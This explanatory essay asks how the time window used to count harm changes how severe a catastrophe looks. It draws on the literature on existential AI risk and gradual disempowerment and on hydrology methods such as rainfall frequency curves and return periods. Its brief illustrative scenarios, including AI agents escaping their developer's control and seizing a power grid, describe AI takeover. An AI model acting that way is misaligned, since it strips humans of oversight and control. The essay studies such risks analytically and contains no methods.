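# Defining the severity of AI catastrophes across timescales, from sudden takeover to gradual disempowerment

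## What severity, duration and time window mean

A disaster that kills three million people in one week and a process that kills three million over thirty years have the same death toll, but the slow process kills only about 1,900 people in an average week. How severe a catastrophe looks therefore depends partly on the time window used to count the harm. The choice of window matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers who expect it to do great harm disagree about how fast that harm would arrive.

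In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize decisive control over human affairs within days to months. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route, in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that many smaller disruptions could weaken society until a trigger causes irreversible collapse, a possibility she calls accumulative risk.

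### Risk, severity and catastrophe

Risk has no single agreed definition. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, defines it as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body, defines it as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences of an activity". Kasirzadeh points out that people also use the word for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its cost. To illustrate the last use, she gives the example of an AI model that gives wrong medical advice in 1 percent of consultations, at an average liability cost of $500,000. The risk is $5,000 per consultation.

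That sum works because "per consultation" specifies what the 1 percent applies to. Statements about the chance of catastrophe need a period of time for the same reason. If the years are independent, a 1 percent chance per year comes to about 26 percent over thirty years and 63 percent over a century, so "a 1 percent risk" is ambiguous unless the period is given. Hydrologists express the same yearly chance as a return period of a hundred years, the average time between events at or above a given size.

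Severity is how much harm an event or process does, in a stated unit such as deaths, dollars or loss of human influence. It covers both the number of people affected and how badly they fare. Some philosophers use the word more narrowly. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sizes risks by scope, intensity and probability, where scope is the number of people at risk and intensity is how badly each of them would fare. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) keeps this scheme but renames intensity "severity". Neither version includes the speed of the harm, but both consider how long it lasts. The worst grade of intensity in 2002, "terminal", means that the victims are destroyed or irreversibly crippled. The worst grade of severity in 2013, "crushing", means death or a lasting and drastic fall in quality of life. The 2013 version also extends scope across time, from harm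 to one person up to "pan-generational" harm, which affects all or almost all future generations.

A catastrophe is an event or process whose severity exceeds some high threshold. The threshold is a matter of convention, and some laws count only the harm from a single incident towards it.

### Five time quantities

Discussions of AI risk often run together five quantities, of which four are lengths of time and one is a date.

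| Quantity | Meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Window | The length of time over which an analyst adds up harm before comparing it with a threshold | Deaths in the five years after an AI-run cyberattack on hospitals |
| Horizon | The period for which a forecaster estimates a risk, which may contain many windows | The chance of an AI takeover by 2100 |
| Onset time | The time from the first harmful step to the point at which the harm is severe | AI agents escape their developer's control in March and hold the power grid by May |
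| Latency | The delay between a cause and the harm it leads to | A company releases a model in one year, and terrorists use it to make a pathogen three years later |
| Point of no return | The moment after which people can no longer prevent the outcome | An army hands its weapons to AI systems that nobody can switch off, years before anyone dies |

Nuclear winter, an example from outside AI, shows how much the measured severity of a catastrophe can depend on the time window alone. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes how smoke from burning cities would rise too high for rain to wash it out, stay up for years, chill the Earth and ruin harvests. Millions of people would die in the explosions, and billions might then starve. Counting deaths over ten years instead of one month could therefore make the war about a thousand times worse. The point of no return for the famine probably comes in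 the first days, since nobody knows how to remove the smoke.

Latency and onset time are easy to confuse because both depend on when we start counting. Bostrom imagines an engineered virus that combines long latency with high virulence. This disaster is fast if we count from the first death, but slow if we count from the virus's release. Counting from the release also includes the period when people could have acted, had they known about the virus.

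The point of no return can come well before most people learn of it. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives an example called "Secret lock-in", in which a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology keeps the dictators in power permanently, and only their inner circle knows it. The point of no return came with the takeover, though everyone else might discover this decades later or never.

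A time window can only set an arbitrary end to an event. The deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic are clearly part of it, and Greaves thinks the educational, economic and cultural damage of the following years arguably should count too. A one-year window would exclude most of that damage, regardless of when one thinks the pandemic ended.

### Harm that adds up and conditions that hold

Deaths add up over time, and later events can't lower the total. If an AI-designed disease kills 40,000 people this year and 60,000 next year, it has killed 100,000 in two years. Dollar losses add up in much the same way, except that people have long disagreed about how much to discount later losses.

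Human influence is a condition that holds to some degree at each moment, like temperature. Kulveit and colleagues point to two rough measures of it in the American economy. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 percent. They argue that the economy serves people tolerably well largely because people do most of the producing and buying.

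Suppose AI pushes labour's share of income down from 60 percent to 50 in one year and to 40 in the next. The shortfall against the original level is 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second. Adding the two gives 30 points, although the share has fallen by only 20, because the sum counts the first year's loss twice. The sum would also keep growing every year even if the share stayed at 40 percent. Adding the yearly changes avoids the double count, but it gives only the difference between the first level and the last, which can be calculated directly.

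One can still multiply a shortfall by the time it lasts, as health economists do with years lived in poor health. The result grows with the time window, but it assumes that ten years with half the influence are as bad as five years with none. That assumption looks doubtful, because people with half their influence can use it to win back the rest, while people with none may have no way to regain any. A threshold for a condition therefore needs both a level and a minimum time that the condition must stay below it.

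The choice of unit can also hide a slow loss. Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people keep considerable wealth, perhaps through owning capital or through state payments, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. GDP may grow quickly, and a count of deaths or dollars lost would then show no harm, however long the window. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, so the count does rise, but possibly long after people have lost the influence that could have prevented the deaths.

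### Time in the definitions of existential catastrophe

For the worst outcomes, philosophers mostly ask whether the loss is permanent instead of measuring it over a fixed window. The reason comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, quoted by Bostrom, which compares a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people with one that kills everyone. Measured by deaths over five years, the second war is about 1 percent worse. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between the first war and peace, because only the second war ends human history. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 lives of normal length could still come.

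On that scale, the difference between a week and thirty years is tiny, because thirty years is 0.000003% of a billion years. Onset time still matters a great deal to anyone trying to prevent the loss, but it hardly changes the size of the loss.

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". How long a harm lasts decides whether it qualifies. A worldwide dark age that eventually ends doesn't qualify, and neither does a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. Bostrom calls such harms extremely horrible but endurable, meaning that humanity could eventually recover.

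He considers speed only when he sorts existential risks into four kinds. "Bangs" are extinctions in a "relatively sudden" disaster. In "crunches", human life goes on, but humanity never develops beyond its present form into what he calls a posthuman one. "Shrieks" are posthuman futures that achieve only a narrow band of what would be possible and desirable. In "whimpers", a posthuman civilisation arises and then drifts, "gradually but irrevocably", until the things we value have all but disappeared. His main example of a whimper is evolutionary competition that wears away our core values. This might take a long time, he writes, but near-term choices may decide whether it begins, and the only feasible remedy may be never to let it start. The point of no return would then come soon, long before the harm.

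By 2013, Bostrom had dropped the speed labels and sorted existential risks into human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. These classes depend on how far civilisation gets and what then goes wrong, so an extinction belongs to the same class whether it takes an afternoon or three centuries.

Ord defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and he too excludes new dark ages. Losing that potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures": a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia with no way out. Ord comes closer than Bostrom to requiring speed. He takes catastrophe to mean "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events "that is bad in sum", in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes and criticises for leaving out slower routes. But a decisive event can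 do its harm slowly. In his estimates for the next hundred years, he dates slow catastrophes, such as those from climate change, by their point of no return, even if the worst damage comes later. His wording does seem to exclude a loss with no decisive moment, where each of many small steps takes away a little of humanity's prospects.

Greaves surveys ways to make such definitions exact, and the main choice is whether to judge an event after the fact or before it. Under the after-the-fact definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody living through a seemingly permanent takeover could be certain that it qualified, because the regime might still fall. A trivial act might also qualify. If helping someone across the road unforeseeably leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later, the help was an existential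 catastrophe, which Greaves finds "arguably a little strange".

She prefers a before-the-fact definition, which uses expected value: the value of each possible future weighted by how probable the evidence makes it. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

Here E(now) is the expected value of the future on present evidence, E(C) is its expected value if C were to happen, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. The fraction α is large. Greaves suggests 90 percent but accepts that 50 percent would also be reasonable. The only date involved is the date of the evaluation, so C may last a minute or a century. E(C) is calculated from what C would cause, so in "Secret lock-in" the takeover counts as the catastrophe. Its discovery doesn't, because it reveals how bad the future is without making it worse.

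The inequality does not require the loss to be permanent. Greaves adds that requirement because of an admittedly unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century, all of them in torment, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss of expected value could match that of extinction, even though the torment ends within two centuries. Adding "permanent" to the definition excludes this case, provided the loss is recalculated from each later date. If it is always calculated from the 2020s, the loss remains forever and the case still counts.

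A loss can count as permanent even if a small chance of recovery remains. Greaves describes a world dictatorship with about a 1 percent chance of overthrow. The takeover drastically lowers the expected value of humanity's future, and she counts it as an existential catastrophe. If humanity's potential meant its best possible future, little would have been lost, because that future is still possible.

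All these authors, then, have permanent losses in mind, and speed appears only in Bostrom's early label for bangs and, less clearly, in Ord's single event. Greaves considers, but does not adopt, one variant that includes a time window. It replaces probabilities based on evidence with objective chances, and a catastrophe occurs between two dates if expected value falls by a large enough fraction from the first to the second. She sets no limit on how far apart the dates may be. Suppose each year brings a decision about AI that could have gone either way, goes badly, and lowers the remaining expected value by 3 percent. (A decline that was certain from the start would already have lowered expected value at the first date.) With α at 50 percent, no single year or decade contains a catastrophe, since ten such years reduce expected value by about 26 percent. The loss passes one half in the twenty-third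 year, so an analyst who compares dates thirty years apart finds an existential catastrophe, while one who checks every ten years finds none.

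## How flood and rainfall science counts extremes by duration

Hydrologists face the window problem whenever they compare storms. A cloudburst that drops 70 mm of rain in an hour is far more extreme than 300 mm spread over ten days when measured over one hour, but far less extreme when measured over ten days. Hydrologists estimate extremes separately for each duration rather than settling on one correct window, and engineers use the estimate that suits the structure at risk.

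The main tool of flood and rainfall scientists is the intensity-duration-frequency curve. For each duration, it gives the average intensity that rainfall exceeds with a stated frequency. Engineers have used these curves since the early 1930s to size drains, culverts and dams. Researchers have since applied the method to food supply shocks and could try it on harm from AI.

### Building a curve

A recording rain gauge measures the rain in each short interval, typically between five minutes and an hour long. *A mathematical framework for studying rainfall intensity-duration-frequency relationships* (Koutsoyiannis, Kozonis and Manetas, 1998) describes how to derive a curve of these relationships from that record. The hydrologist picks a duration, such as one hour, and slides a window of that length along the whole record, averaging the rain inside it at each position. She then keeps only the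 largest average from each year.

The window has to slide because a storm's heaviest rain can fall across the boundary between two fixed windows. If 60 mm falls steadily between 11:30 and 12:30, the total for each clock hour is only 30 mm. Fixed windows of any length can miss up to half of the true maximum this way.

Next she fits a probability distribution to the forty numbers. Statisticians have families of distributions made for the largest value in a batch, and the Gumbel distribution is the one that hydrologists use most for this purpose. It has two parameters, a location and a scale, and the simplest way to find them is from the average and the standard deviation (a measure of spread). Suppose the yearly one-hour maxima average 31.2 mm, with a standard deviation of 11.2 mm. The scale is 11.2 × √6/π, or 8.7 mm, and the location is 31.2 − 0.577 × 8.7, or 26.2 mm. The depth of rain with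 a return period of T years is then

depth = location + scale × {−ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)]}

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a return period of two years the part in curly brackets is 0.37, which gives a depth of 29 mm. For a hundred years it's 4.60, which gives 66 mm.

Repeating the work for durations such as ten minutes, six hours and a day gives a set of depths for each one. Dividing each depth by its duration gives an intensity. In an example from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, two inches of rain in fifteen minutes is an intensity of eight inches an hour. Joining the hundred-year intensities across all durations gives the hundred-year curve, and the two-year curve is made the same way.

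Koutsoyiannis and colleagues stress that "duration" means the length of the averaging window, not how long a storm lasts. The wettest ten days of a year might include three separate storms, or one afternoon of heavy rain and nine dry days.

### The general formula

Hydrologists often replace the separate points with a single formula. The version that Koutsoyiannis and colleagues propose is

i = a(T) / (d + θ)^η

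Here i is the average rainfall intensity, d is the duration and T is the return period. The term a(T) grows with the return period because rarer rain is heavier. The constant θ (theta) keeps the intensity finite as the duration approaches zero, and the exponent η (eta), which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly intensity falls as the duration increases. Both constants come from the local rainfall record.

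The formula must meet two logical requirements. Total depth, i × d, must grow with duration, since the wettest day must bring at least as much rain as the wettest hour. Curves for different return periods must also never cross, because the hundred-year rain would then be lighter than the ten-year rain at some duration. Holding θ and η constant and letting only a(T) vary prevents crossing.

Earlier engineers mostly chose a(T) for convenience, often as a simple power of T. Koutsoyiannis and colleagues show that there is no need to guess, because the distribution fitted to the yearly maxima already determines it. For the Gumbel distribution,

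a(T) = λ{ψ − ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)]}

where λ (lambda) sets the scale and ψ (psi) the location.

NOAA publishes such estimates for the United States in Atlas 14. On its *Precipitation Frequency Data Server*, a user can click on a rain gauge and get a table of depths. A made-up station with λ = 10, ψ = 3, θ = 0.2 and η = 0.75 illustrates how the numbers in such a table are related. Durations are in hours and intensities in millimetres an hour.

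| Window | 2-year depth | 100-year depth | 100-year intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 29 mm | 66 mm | 66 mm an hour |
| 24 hours | 74 mm | 167 mm | 7.0 mm an hour |
| 10 days | 132 mm | 299 mm | 1.2 mm an hour |

Suppose the cloudburst and the wet spell from the start of this section hit the station in different years. The cloudburst brings 70 mm in one hour, with no other rain that week or the next. The wet spell brings 300 mm over ten days, including 60 mm on the wettest day and 10 mm in the wettest hour.

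| Window | Cloudburst | Wet spell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 70 mm, return period about 150 years | 10 mm, exceeded almost every year |
| 24 hours | 70 mm, about 1.8 years | 60 mm, about 1.4 years |
| 10 days | 70 mm, exceeded almost every year | 300 mm, about 100 years |

The two events switch rank at some duration between one and ten days, so neither can be called "the hundred-year storm" without stating a duration. Neither is unusual over 24 hours, so an analyst who kept only daily totals would find two ordinary years.

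The formula makes the strong assumption that a(T) doesn't depend on d, so in the made-up table the hundred-year depth is 2.26 times the two-year depth at every duration. Koutsoyiannis and colleagues report that real curves fit this pattern well in numerous studies, but they are referring to durations of up to a day or two. Thunderstorms cause most hourly extremes and slow weather systems cause most two-week extremes, so it would be surprising if the pattern held at every duration.

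### How far beyond the record can the curve go?

A forty-year record has only a one-in-three chance of containing a hundred-year event. The estimated hundred-year depth therefore depends mainly on the shape of the fitted distribution, and different shapes can fit the ordinary years equally well.

The main alternative to the Gumbel distribution is the generalised extreme value distribution, which adds a third parameter, κ (kappa), for how slowly the probability of very large values falls. When κ is zero, it reduces to the Gumbel. Suppose the made-up station has a κ of 0.15, with λ and ψ as before. The two-year depths then differ from the Gumbel values by about 0.3 percent, too little for any gauge to detect. The hundred-year depths are 27 percent higher than the Gumbel values, and the thousand-year depths 53 percent higher. Forty years of data can easily be too little to tell the two distributions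 apart, and choosing the wrong one causes the largest errors for the rare events that matter most.

A single wrong entry can also hide an extreme. NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) describes a gauge at Murfreesboro, North Carolina, where an observer wrote down 11.10 inches of rain on 16 September 1999, during Hurricane Floyd, but the archive listed 1.10 inches. The largest rainfall of a generation therefore appeared in the archive as just a wet day. NOAA's staff found the mistake by checking the handwritten form.

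Hydrologists reduce these problems by pooling records from nearby stations, assuming that places with similar weather have similarly shaped distributions. Twenty gauges with forty years of records each hold far more information than one gauge, though less than 800 independent years would, because one storm often hits several of them. NOAA also checks its estimates for consistency across durations and publishes a 90 percent confidence interval with each.

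### What a hundred-year event means

The return period of a given depth of rain is T = 1/(1 − F), where F is the probability that a year's maximum stays below that depth. For a hundred-year rainfall, F is 0.99. These events need not be evenly spaced, so two can come in successive years.

The chance of meeting at least one over a longer horizon follows from the chance of meeting none. One year passes without a hundred-year event with probability 0.99. If the years are independent, two pass with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and thirty with probability 0.99^30, which is 0.74. Subtracting that from 1 gives the 26 percent mentioned earlier, the chance of at least one event in the thirty years of a typical American mortgage:

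1 − 0.99^30 = 0.26

Keeping the chance of a flood low over decades requires a strict yearly limit. Limiting the chance to 10 percent over thirty years requires protection against the 285-year event, and limiting it to 1 percent requires protection against roughly the 3,000-year event.

A hundred-year depth applies to one duration at one place. Forecasters who track rainfall over an hour, a day and ten days have a separate hundred-year depth for each. The chance that rain exceeds at least one of the three in a given year is 1 percent if the extremes always come together and almost 3 percent if they are independent, and real climates fall somewhere between. So a reporter who waits until after a storm to pick the duration at which it looks rarest will find hundred-year events much more often than once a century. Picking the place afterwards has a larger effect. In a country with a thousand gauges,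 an average of ten a year will exceed their own hundred-year depth for a given duration.

### Where one event ends and the next begins

Keeping only each year's largest value avoids most arguments about what counts as one event, but it throws away information. If one year has storms of 90 and 80 mm and the next year's largest is 40 mm, this method keeps the 40 mm storm and drops the 80 mm one.

The alternative is to keep every value above a threshold, whatever year it falls in. Hydrologists then need a rule for separating events, because a sliding window would otherwise count the same storm many times. Koutsoyiannis and colleagues keep a value only if it exceeds the threshold, is the largest within a set time on either side, and comes at least that long after the previous event. They suggest a gap of one or more days, chosen so that successive events are nearly independent.

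The minimum gap required between events changes how many are counted from the same rainfall. Suppose a station records 50 mm of rain on a Monday, 60 mm on the Wednesday and 55 mm on the following Tuesday, all above the threshold. With a minimum gap of one day, these are three events. With a gap of three days, the Monday storm is not counted and there are two events. With a gap of a week, only the Wednesday storm counts.

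For rare events, counting every storm above a threshold gives nearly the same return period as counting only the largest storm each year. A rainfall level exceeded once every hundred years on average by the first method has a return period of 100.5 years by the second. The difference is larger for common events. A once-a-year event by the first method has a return period of 1.6 years by the second, because some years have several such storms and others have none. NOAA recommends using yearly maxima for extreme events and the threshold method for smaller ones.

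River floods usually have to be further apart than rainfall events to count as separate. A big river may still be high from one storm when the next arrives, so water from the first storm raises the second peak. Hydrologists therefore often require a longer gap for larger basins, and the flow must drop well below both peaks in between. If it doesn't drop that far, they treat the two peaks as one flood, even if unrelated storms caused them.

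Whether extreme rain has become more common also depends on whether one counts storms or the places they hit. Environmental News Network's *The Changing Shape of Extreme Rain in the U.S.* reports on research led by the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, which looked at how much of the surrounding area each extreme rainfall soaked on the same day. Since 1980, the average weather station in the eastern half of the country has recorded a growing number of days of extreme rain, while the number of separate extreme events may have fallen. Both can be true if each event now covers more ground and so reaches more stations.

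Sliding-window totals require no such rule. They include all the rain that falls within the window, whether from one storm or five, which suits hydrologists who care more about how much water arrives than about which storms produced it.

### Critical duration

An engineer with estimates for every duration still has to choose which duration to use. The choice depends on the time of concentration, which is how long water takes to flow from the most remote point of a catchment (the area that drains to one outlet) to the outlet.

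Suppose ten hectares of paved city at the made-up station drain into a single pipe, with a time of concentration of ten minutes. This example assumes that 90 percent of the rain runs off and that the drained area grows evenly with travel time. The hundred-year rain for five minutes falls at 196 mm an hour, but it stops before water from the far half of the area has reached the pipe. Only half the area contributes at any moment, and the flow peaks at 2.4 cubic metres a second. In the hundred-year rain for thirty minutes, the whole area contributes, but the intensity is only 99 mm an hour and the flow peaks at 2.5 cubic metres a second. The ten-minute rain lasts just long enough for the whole area to contribute and still averages 161 mm an hour, so the flow peaks at 4.0 cubic metres a second. Ten minutes is therefore the critical duration, the duration of rainfall that produces the highest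 peak flow in this pipe. A pipe built for 3 cubic metres a second could carry the hundred-year rain for five minutes or for thirty, but it would overflow in the hundred-year rain for ten.

A large river basin responds over days or weeks. A cloudburst of 70 mm over 20 square kilometres brings 1.4 million cubic metres of water, which can wreck a village and barely show at the mouth of a great river. Ten days of rain that total 300 mm over a basin of 50,000 square kilometres bring 15 billion cubic metres, about ten thousand times as much. The city drain would hardly notice the wet spell, at 10 mm in its worst hour. (Curves for a single gauge also overstate short, intense rain for a large basin, since a cloudburst almost never covers all of it at once. Engineers scale the depths down to allow for this.)

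Storage also lengthens the critical duration. Suppose the city sends its runoff into a pond that can release only 0.1 cubic metres a second. The pond holds the total inflow minus what has drained. The hundred-year rain for one hour leaves about 5,600 cubic metres in the pond, and the hundred-year rain for nine hours leaves about 8,400. The hundred-year rain for twenty-four hours leaves only 6,400, because the outlet has had time to drain more of the water. So for the same streets and rainfall, the critical duration is ten minutes for the pipe and about nine hours for the pond.

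The thing at risk therefore determines which duration matters. The return period is chosen differently, according to how often a city will tolerate flooded streets, which depends on what flooding costs and what residents will pay to avoid it. The ten minutes the water takes to reach the pipe is fixed unless the city rebuilds the drains.

Even when rainfall is measured over the right duration, a hundred-year rain does not necessarily cause a hundred-year flood. Heavy rain on dry soil may mostly soak in, while moderate rain on saturated ground or melting snow may run straight into the river. Measuring only from the start of the storm leaves out the earlier weeks of weather that affected how much water the ground could absorb.

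### Drought

Droughts develop more slowly than floods, and hydrologists also measure them over several time windows at once. Thomas McKee and colleagues at Colorado State University introduced the Standardized Precipitation Index in 1993. It compares rainfall over a recent period, usually 1 to 24 months, with rainfall over the same months in other years.

To calculate the three-month index for the end of March, a hydrologist adds up the rain from January to March in every year on record. She fits a distribution to those totals, usually a gamma distribution because the totals can't be negative and are sometimes very high. She then finds the probability of a total at or below this year's and converts it to the matching point on a standard bell curve. An index of 0 means that about half of years are at least as dry in those months, −1 means about 16 percent are, and −2 means about 2 percent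 are.

Farmers and water companies need different windows because one to three months of low rain dries out topsoil and hurts crops, while reservoirs and groundwater may take a year or more to respond. After eleven very dry months and one wet one, the one-month index for a place may be +1 while its twelve-month index is −1.5. The drought may then be over for farmers but not for the water company.

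A drought lasts for a time, like the loss of influence discussed earlier, so it needs a rule for when it starts and ends. McKee's rule counts a drought when the index stays below zero and falls to −1 or lower. The drought starts in the month the index first went negative and ends when the index turns positive. Nobody can know in that first month that a drought has begun, because most dips below zero end before the index reaches −1.

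### When the baseline moves

All these estimates assume that the future will resemble the record. Hydrologists call this assumption stationarity, and a warming climate breaks it because warmer air can hold more water vapour and so feed heavier rain.

Irizarry-Ortiz, a researcher at the US Geological Survey, estimated how much extreme rainfall in Florida might grow. *Development of projected depth-duration-frequency curves for precipitation in Florida* (2026) multiplies present depths by median factors of 1.04 to 1.18 for 2020 to 2059 and 1.04 to 1.23 for 2050 to 2089, depending on the region, duration and return period. Small changes in the size of extremes produce large changes in how often they exceed a fixed threshold. If every depth at the made-up station grew by 4 percent, the old hundred-year depth would have a return period of about 75 years. With 18 percent growth it would be about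 32 years, and with 23 percent about 25.

A shift of this size may already have happened in some places. A 2023 analysis by First Street, a nonprofit that studies climate risk, found that hundred-year rainfall had become four times as likely in 20 percent of the United States, according to the Daily Herald's *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall*. That raises the yearly chance from 1 percent to 4 percent, and the chance of at least one such event in thirty years from 26 percent to 71 percent.

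The thirty-year calculation still works if the yearly probability changes, but one has to multiply together the separate chances of escaping an event in each year, then subtract the result from 1. If the yearly chance rises steadily from 1 percent to 3 percent over thirty years, the chance of at least one event is about 45 percent. The term "the hundred-year event" then needs a date, because the 1 percent chance holds only for a particular year. This matters most for long-lived structures. Dan Walker, a geologist quoted in the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Good news for engineers* (2025), puts the working life of much American infrastructure at 50 to 100 years.

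Atlas 14, the American set of rainfall estimates, still assumes that the chance of extreme rainfall does not change over time, and its figures for Ohio and Kentucky date from 2004. Its successor, Atlas 15, will drop that assumption. According to NOAA, it will cover durations from 5 minutes to 60 days in two volumes. Volume 1 will estimate present risk, allowing for trends in past observations, and Volume 2 will use climate models to adjust those estimates for the future. The FLOODS Act of December 2022 authorises NOAA to update the estimates at least once every ten years.

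Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review of Volume 2 in the spring of 2025. The Daily Herald reported in July that work had been on hold for months, but ASCE dates the halt to 10 July, days after floods in Texas killed at least 135 people, and reports that work resumed about a week later. NOAA had planned to release preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states at the start of 2026, but as of May 2026 it expected to release them by September, with a public review to follow before publication. Atlas 14 remains the national standard until NOAA publishes the new estimates.

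Volume 2 gives its estimates by level of global warming, from 1.5°C to 5°C, according to NOAA's questions for reviewers. NOAA also asks reviewers whether emission scenarios would be a useful addition. An engineer can look up the hundred-year rain for a world 2°C warmer without knowing when warming will reach that level, which nobody can predict precisely. She still has to decide how much warming to expect before her bridge wears out.

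## A sudden hazard and a slow hazard compared over different windows

The choice of window can reverse the ranking of two hazards, as it did for the cloudburst and the wet spell. In a hypothetical example, a sudden hazard strikes once every fifty years on average and kills a million people within a week each time. A slow hazard kills 100,000 people a year for thirty years. An analyst studies both over those thirty years and calls a hazard catastrophic if it kills at least 500,000 people in any window of a chosen length within that period.

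One strike of the sudden hazard passes the threshold in any window of a week or longer. Its chance of counting as a catastrophe is therefore the chance that it strikes at least once:

1 − e^(−0.02 × 30) = 0.45

The slow hazard either never counts or always does, depending on the window.

| Window | Deaths from the slow hazard | Chance that the slow hazard counts | Chance that the sudden hazard counts |
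|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1,900 | 0% | 45% |
| 1 year | 100,000 | 0% | 45% |
| 5 years | 500,000 | 100% | 45% |
| 30 years | 3 million | 100% | 45% |

With a one-year window, the analyst would report a 45 percent chance of catastrophe from the sudden hazard and none from the slow one. Yet the expected number of deaths over the 30 years is 600,000 from the sudden hazard (0.02 × 30 × 1 million) and 3 million from the slow one. The slow hazard is also very likely to kill more people than the sudden one. The sudden hazard has a 55 percent chance of killing nobody, and only about a 2 percent chance of striking the three or more times needed to match the slow hazard's toll.

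People often have reason to consider catastrophes separately, because a million deaths in a week can overwhelm hospitals and governments that would cope with the same number over a decade. The analyst could drop the threshold and compare expected deaths, but that comparison would not capture this difference.

### A threshold that grows with the window

A fixed threshold has an obvious flaw: given a long enough window, almost any steady cause of death will pass it. One remedy is to raise the threshold as the window gets longer:

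threshold = 500,000 × w^k

Here w is the window in years, and k is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how fast the threshold grows as w increases. The slow hazard kills 100,000 × w people in w years, so it meets the threshold once w reaches 5^(1/(1 − k)).

At k = 0 the threshold doesn't grow with the window, and the slow hazard counts from five years, as before. At k = 0.5 it counts from twenty-five years, when the threshold and the death toll are both 2.5 million. At k = 1 the threshold is 500,000 deaths for every year of the window, and the slow hazard never counts because it kills only a fifth as many. It also never counts at any k above about 0.53, because it would need more than the thirty years it lasts to reach the threshold.

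The growing threshold also affects the sudden hazard. At k = 0.5, a single strike counts only in windows of up to four years. Over ten years, one strike and the slow hazard each kill a million people, but the threshold is 1.6 million. An analyst who used only a ten-year window would therefore miss both. She has to check many windows and count a hazard if it passes the threshold in any of them.

Choosing k is a value judgement about how much speed matters. With k = 0, a given number of deaths is equally bad however slowly they occur. With k = 1, only the rate of killing matters. With k = 0.5, a harm that takes four times as long must kill twice as many people to be equally bad. People who agree on every death toll can still disagree about k, so it can't be determined from mortality statistics.

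A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *things usually end slowly* favors focusing on rapid extinctions because "we don't have as much time to prevent them!" That is a good reason to prepare for fast harms first, at least if people would use the extra time they have with slow harms, but it doesn't make slow deaths less bad.

In some other fields, k is something that researchers can measure. Peruccacci, Brunetti and colleagues (2017), in *Rainfall thresholds for possible landslide occurrence in Italy*, collected 2,309 rainfall events that set off landslides between 1996 and 2014. They then fitted a line that leaves 5 percent of those events below it:

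E = 7.7 × D^0.39

E is the total rain in millimetres and D is the duration in hours. The threshold is about 8 mm over one hour, 27 mm over a day and 65 mm over ten days. The exponent of 0.39 comes from the landslide data, but the 5 percent is a chosen limit on the share of landslides a warning system may miss.

Toxicologists have a similar rule. The National Research Council's *Standing Operating Procedures for Developing Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Hazardous Chemicals* (2001) gives it as C^n × t = constant, where C is the concentration of a chemical, t is the exposure time and n depends on the chemical and the type of injury. If n is 1, only the total dose, C × t, matters. If n is 2, causing the same injury at half the concentration takes four times as long, and so twice the total dose. The harmful dose then grows with the square root of time, as the death threshold does at k = 0.5.

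A poison can do less harm when the dose is spread out because the body clears some of it during that time, just as a hillside drains between showers. Societies also recover from losses, so part of the case for a threshold that grows with the length of the window may rest on that recovery.

### How recovery time sets the window

Suppose damage fades at a rate proportional to how much of it remains. The time constant R is the time it takes to fall to 37 percent of its starting level if no new harm arrives. "Damage" can't mean the deaths themselves, since the dead don't come back. It means the strain on everyone else, such as missing workers and crowded hospitals, and the unit is the number of fresh deaths that would cause the same strain. After t years of the slow hazard,

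damage = 100,000 × R × (1 − e^(−t/R))

If R is 2 years, damage from the slow hazard levels off near 200,000, well below the threshold of 500,000. If R is 20 years, it passes the threshold before the end of the sixth year and reaches about 1.55 million by year 30. When the sudden hazard strikes, damage rises to about a million in both cases, then stays above 500,000 for about seventeen months if R is 2 years and about fourteen years if R is 20.

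Damage settles at 100,000 × R, the number of people the slow hazard kills in R years. A society that recovers in about two years is therefore strained by roughly the last two years of harm, and an analyst measuring that strain should use a window of about that length. Recovery time serves the same purpose here as critical duration does for a drain or a pond.

The model also explains where a growing threshold might come from. For damage to reach 500,000, a harm spread evenly over d years must kill

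500,000 × (d/R) / (1 − e^(−d/R))

people. When d is much shorter than R, this is close to 500,000 whatever the duration, which corresponds to k = 0. When d is much longer than R, it grows in proportion to d, which corresponds to k = 1. A harm that lasts thirty years has to kill 7.5 million people if R is 2 years but only about 970,000 if R is 20. The slow hazard's 3 million deaths fall well short of the first figure and are three times the second.

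Knowing R wouldn't remove the value judgement, though. Someone who cares about the deaths themselves, not only the strain on survivors, would still choose k = 0 for a society that recovered in a month.

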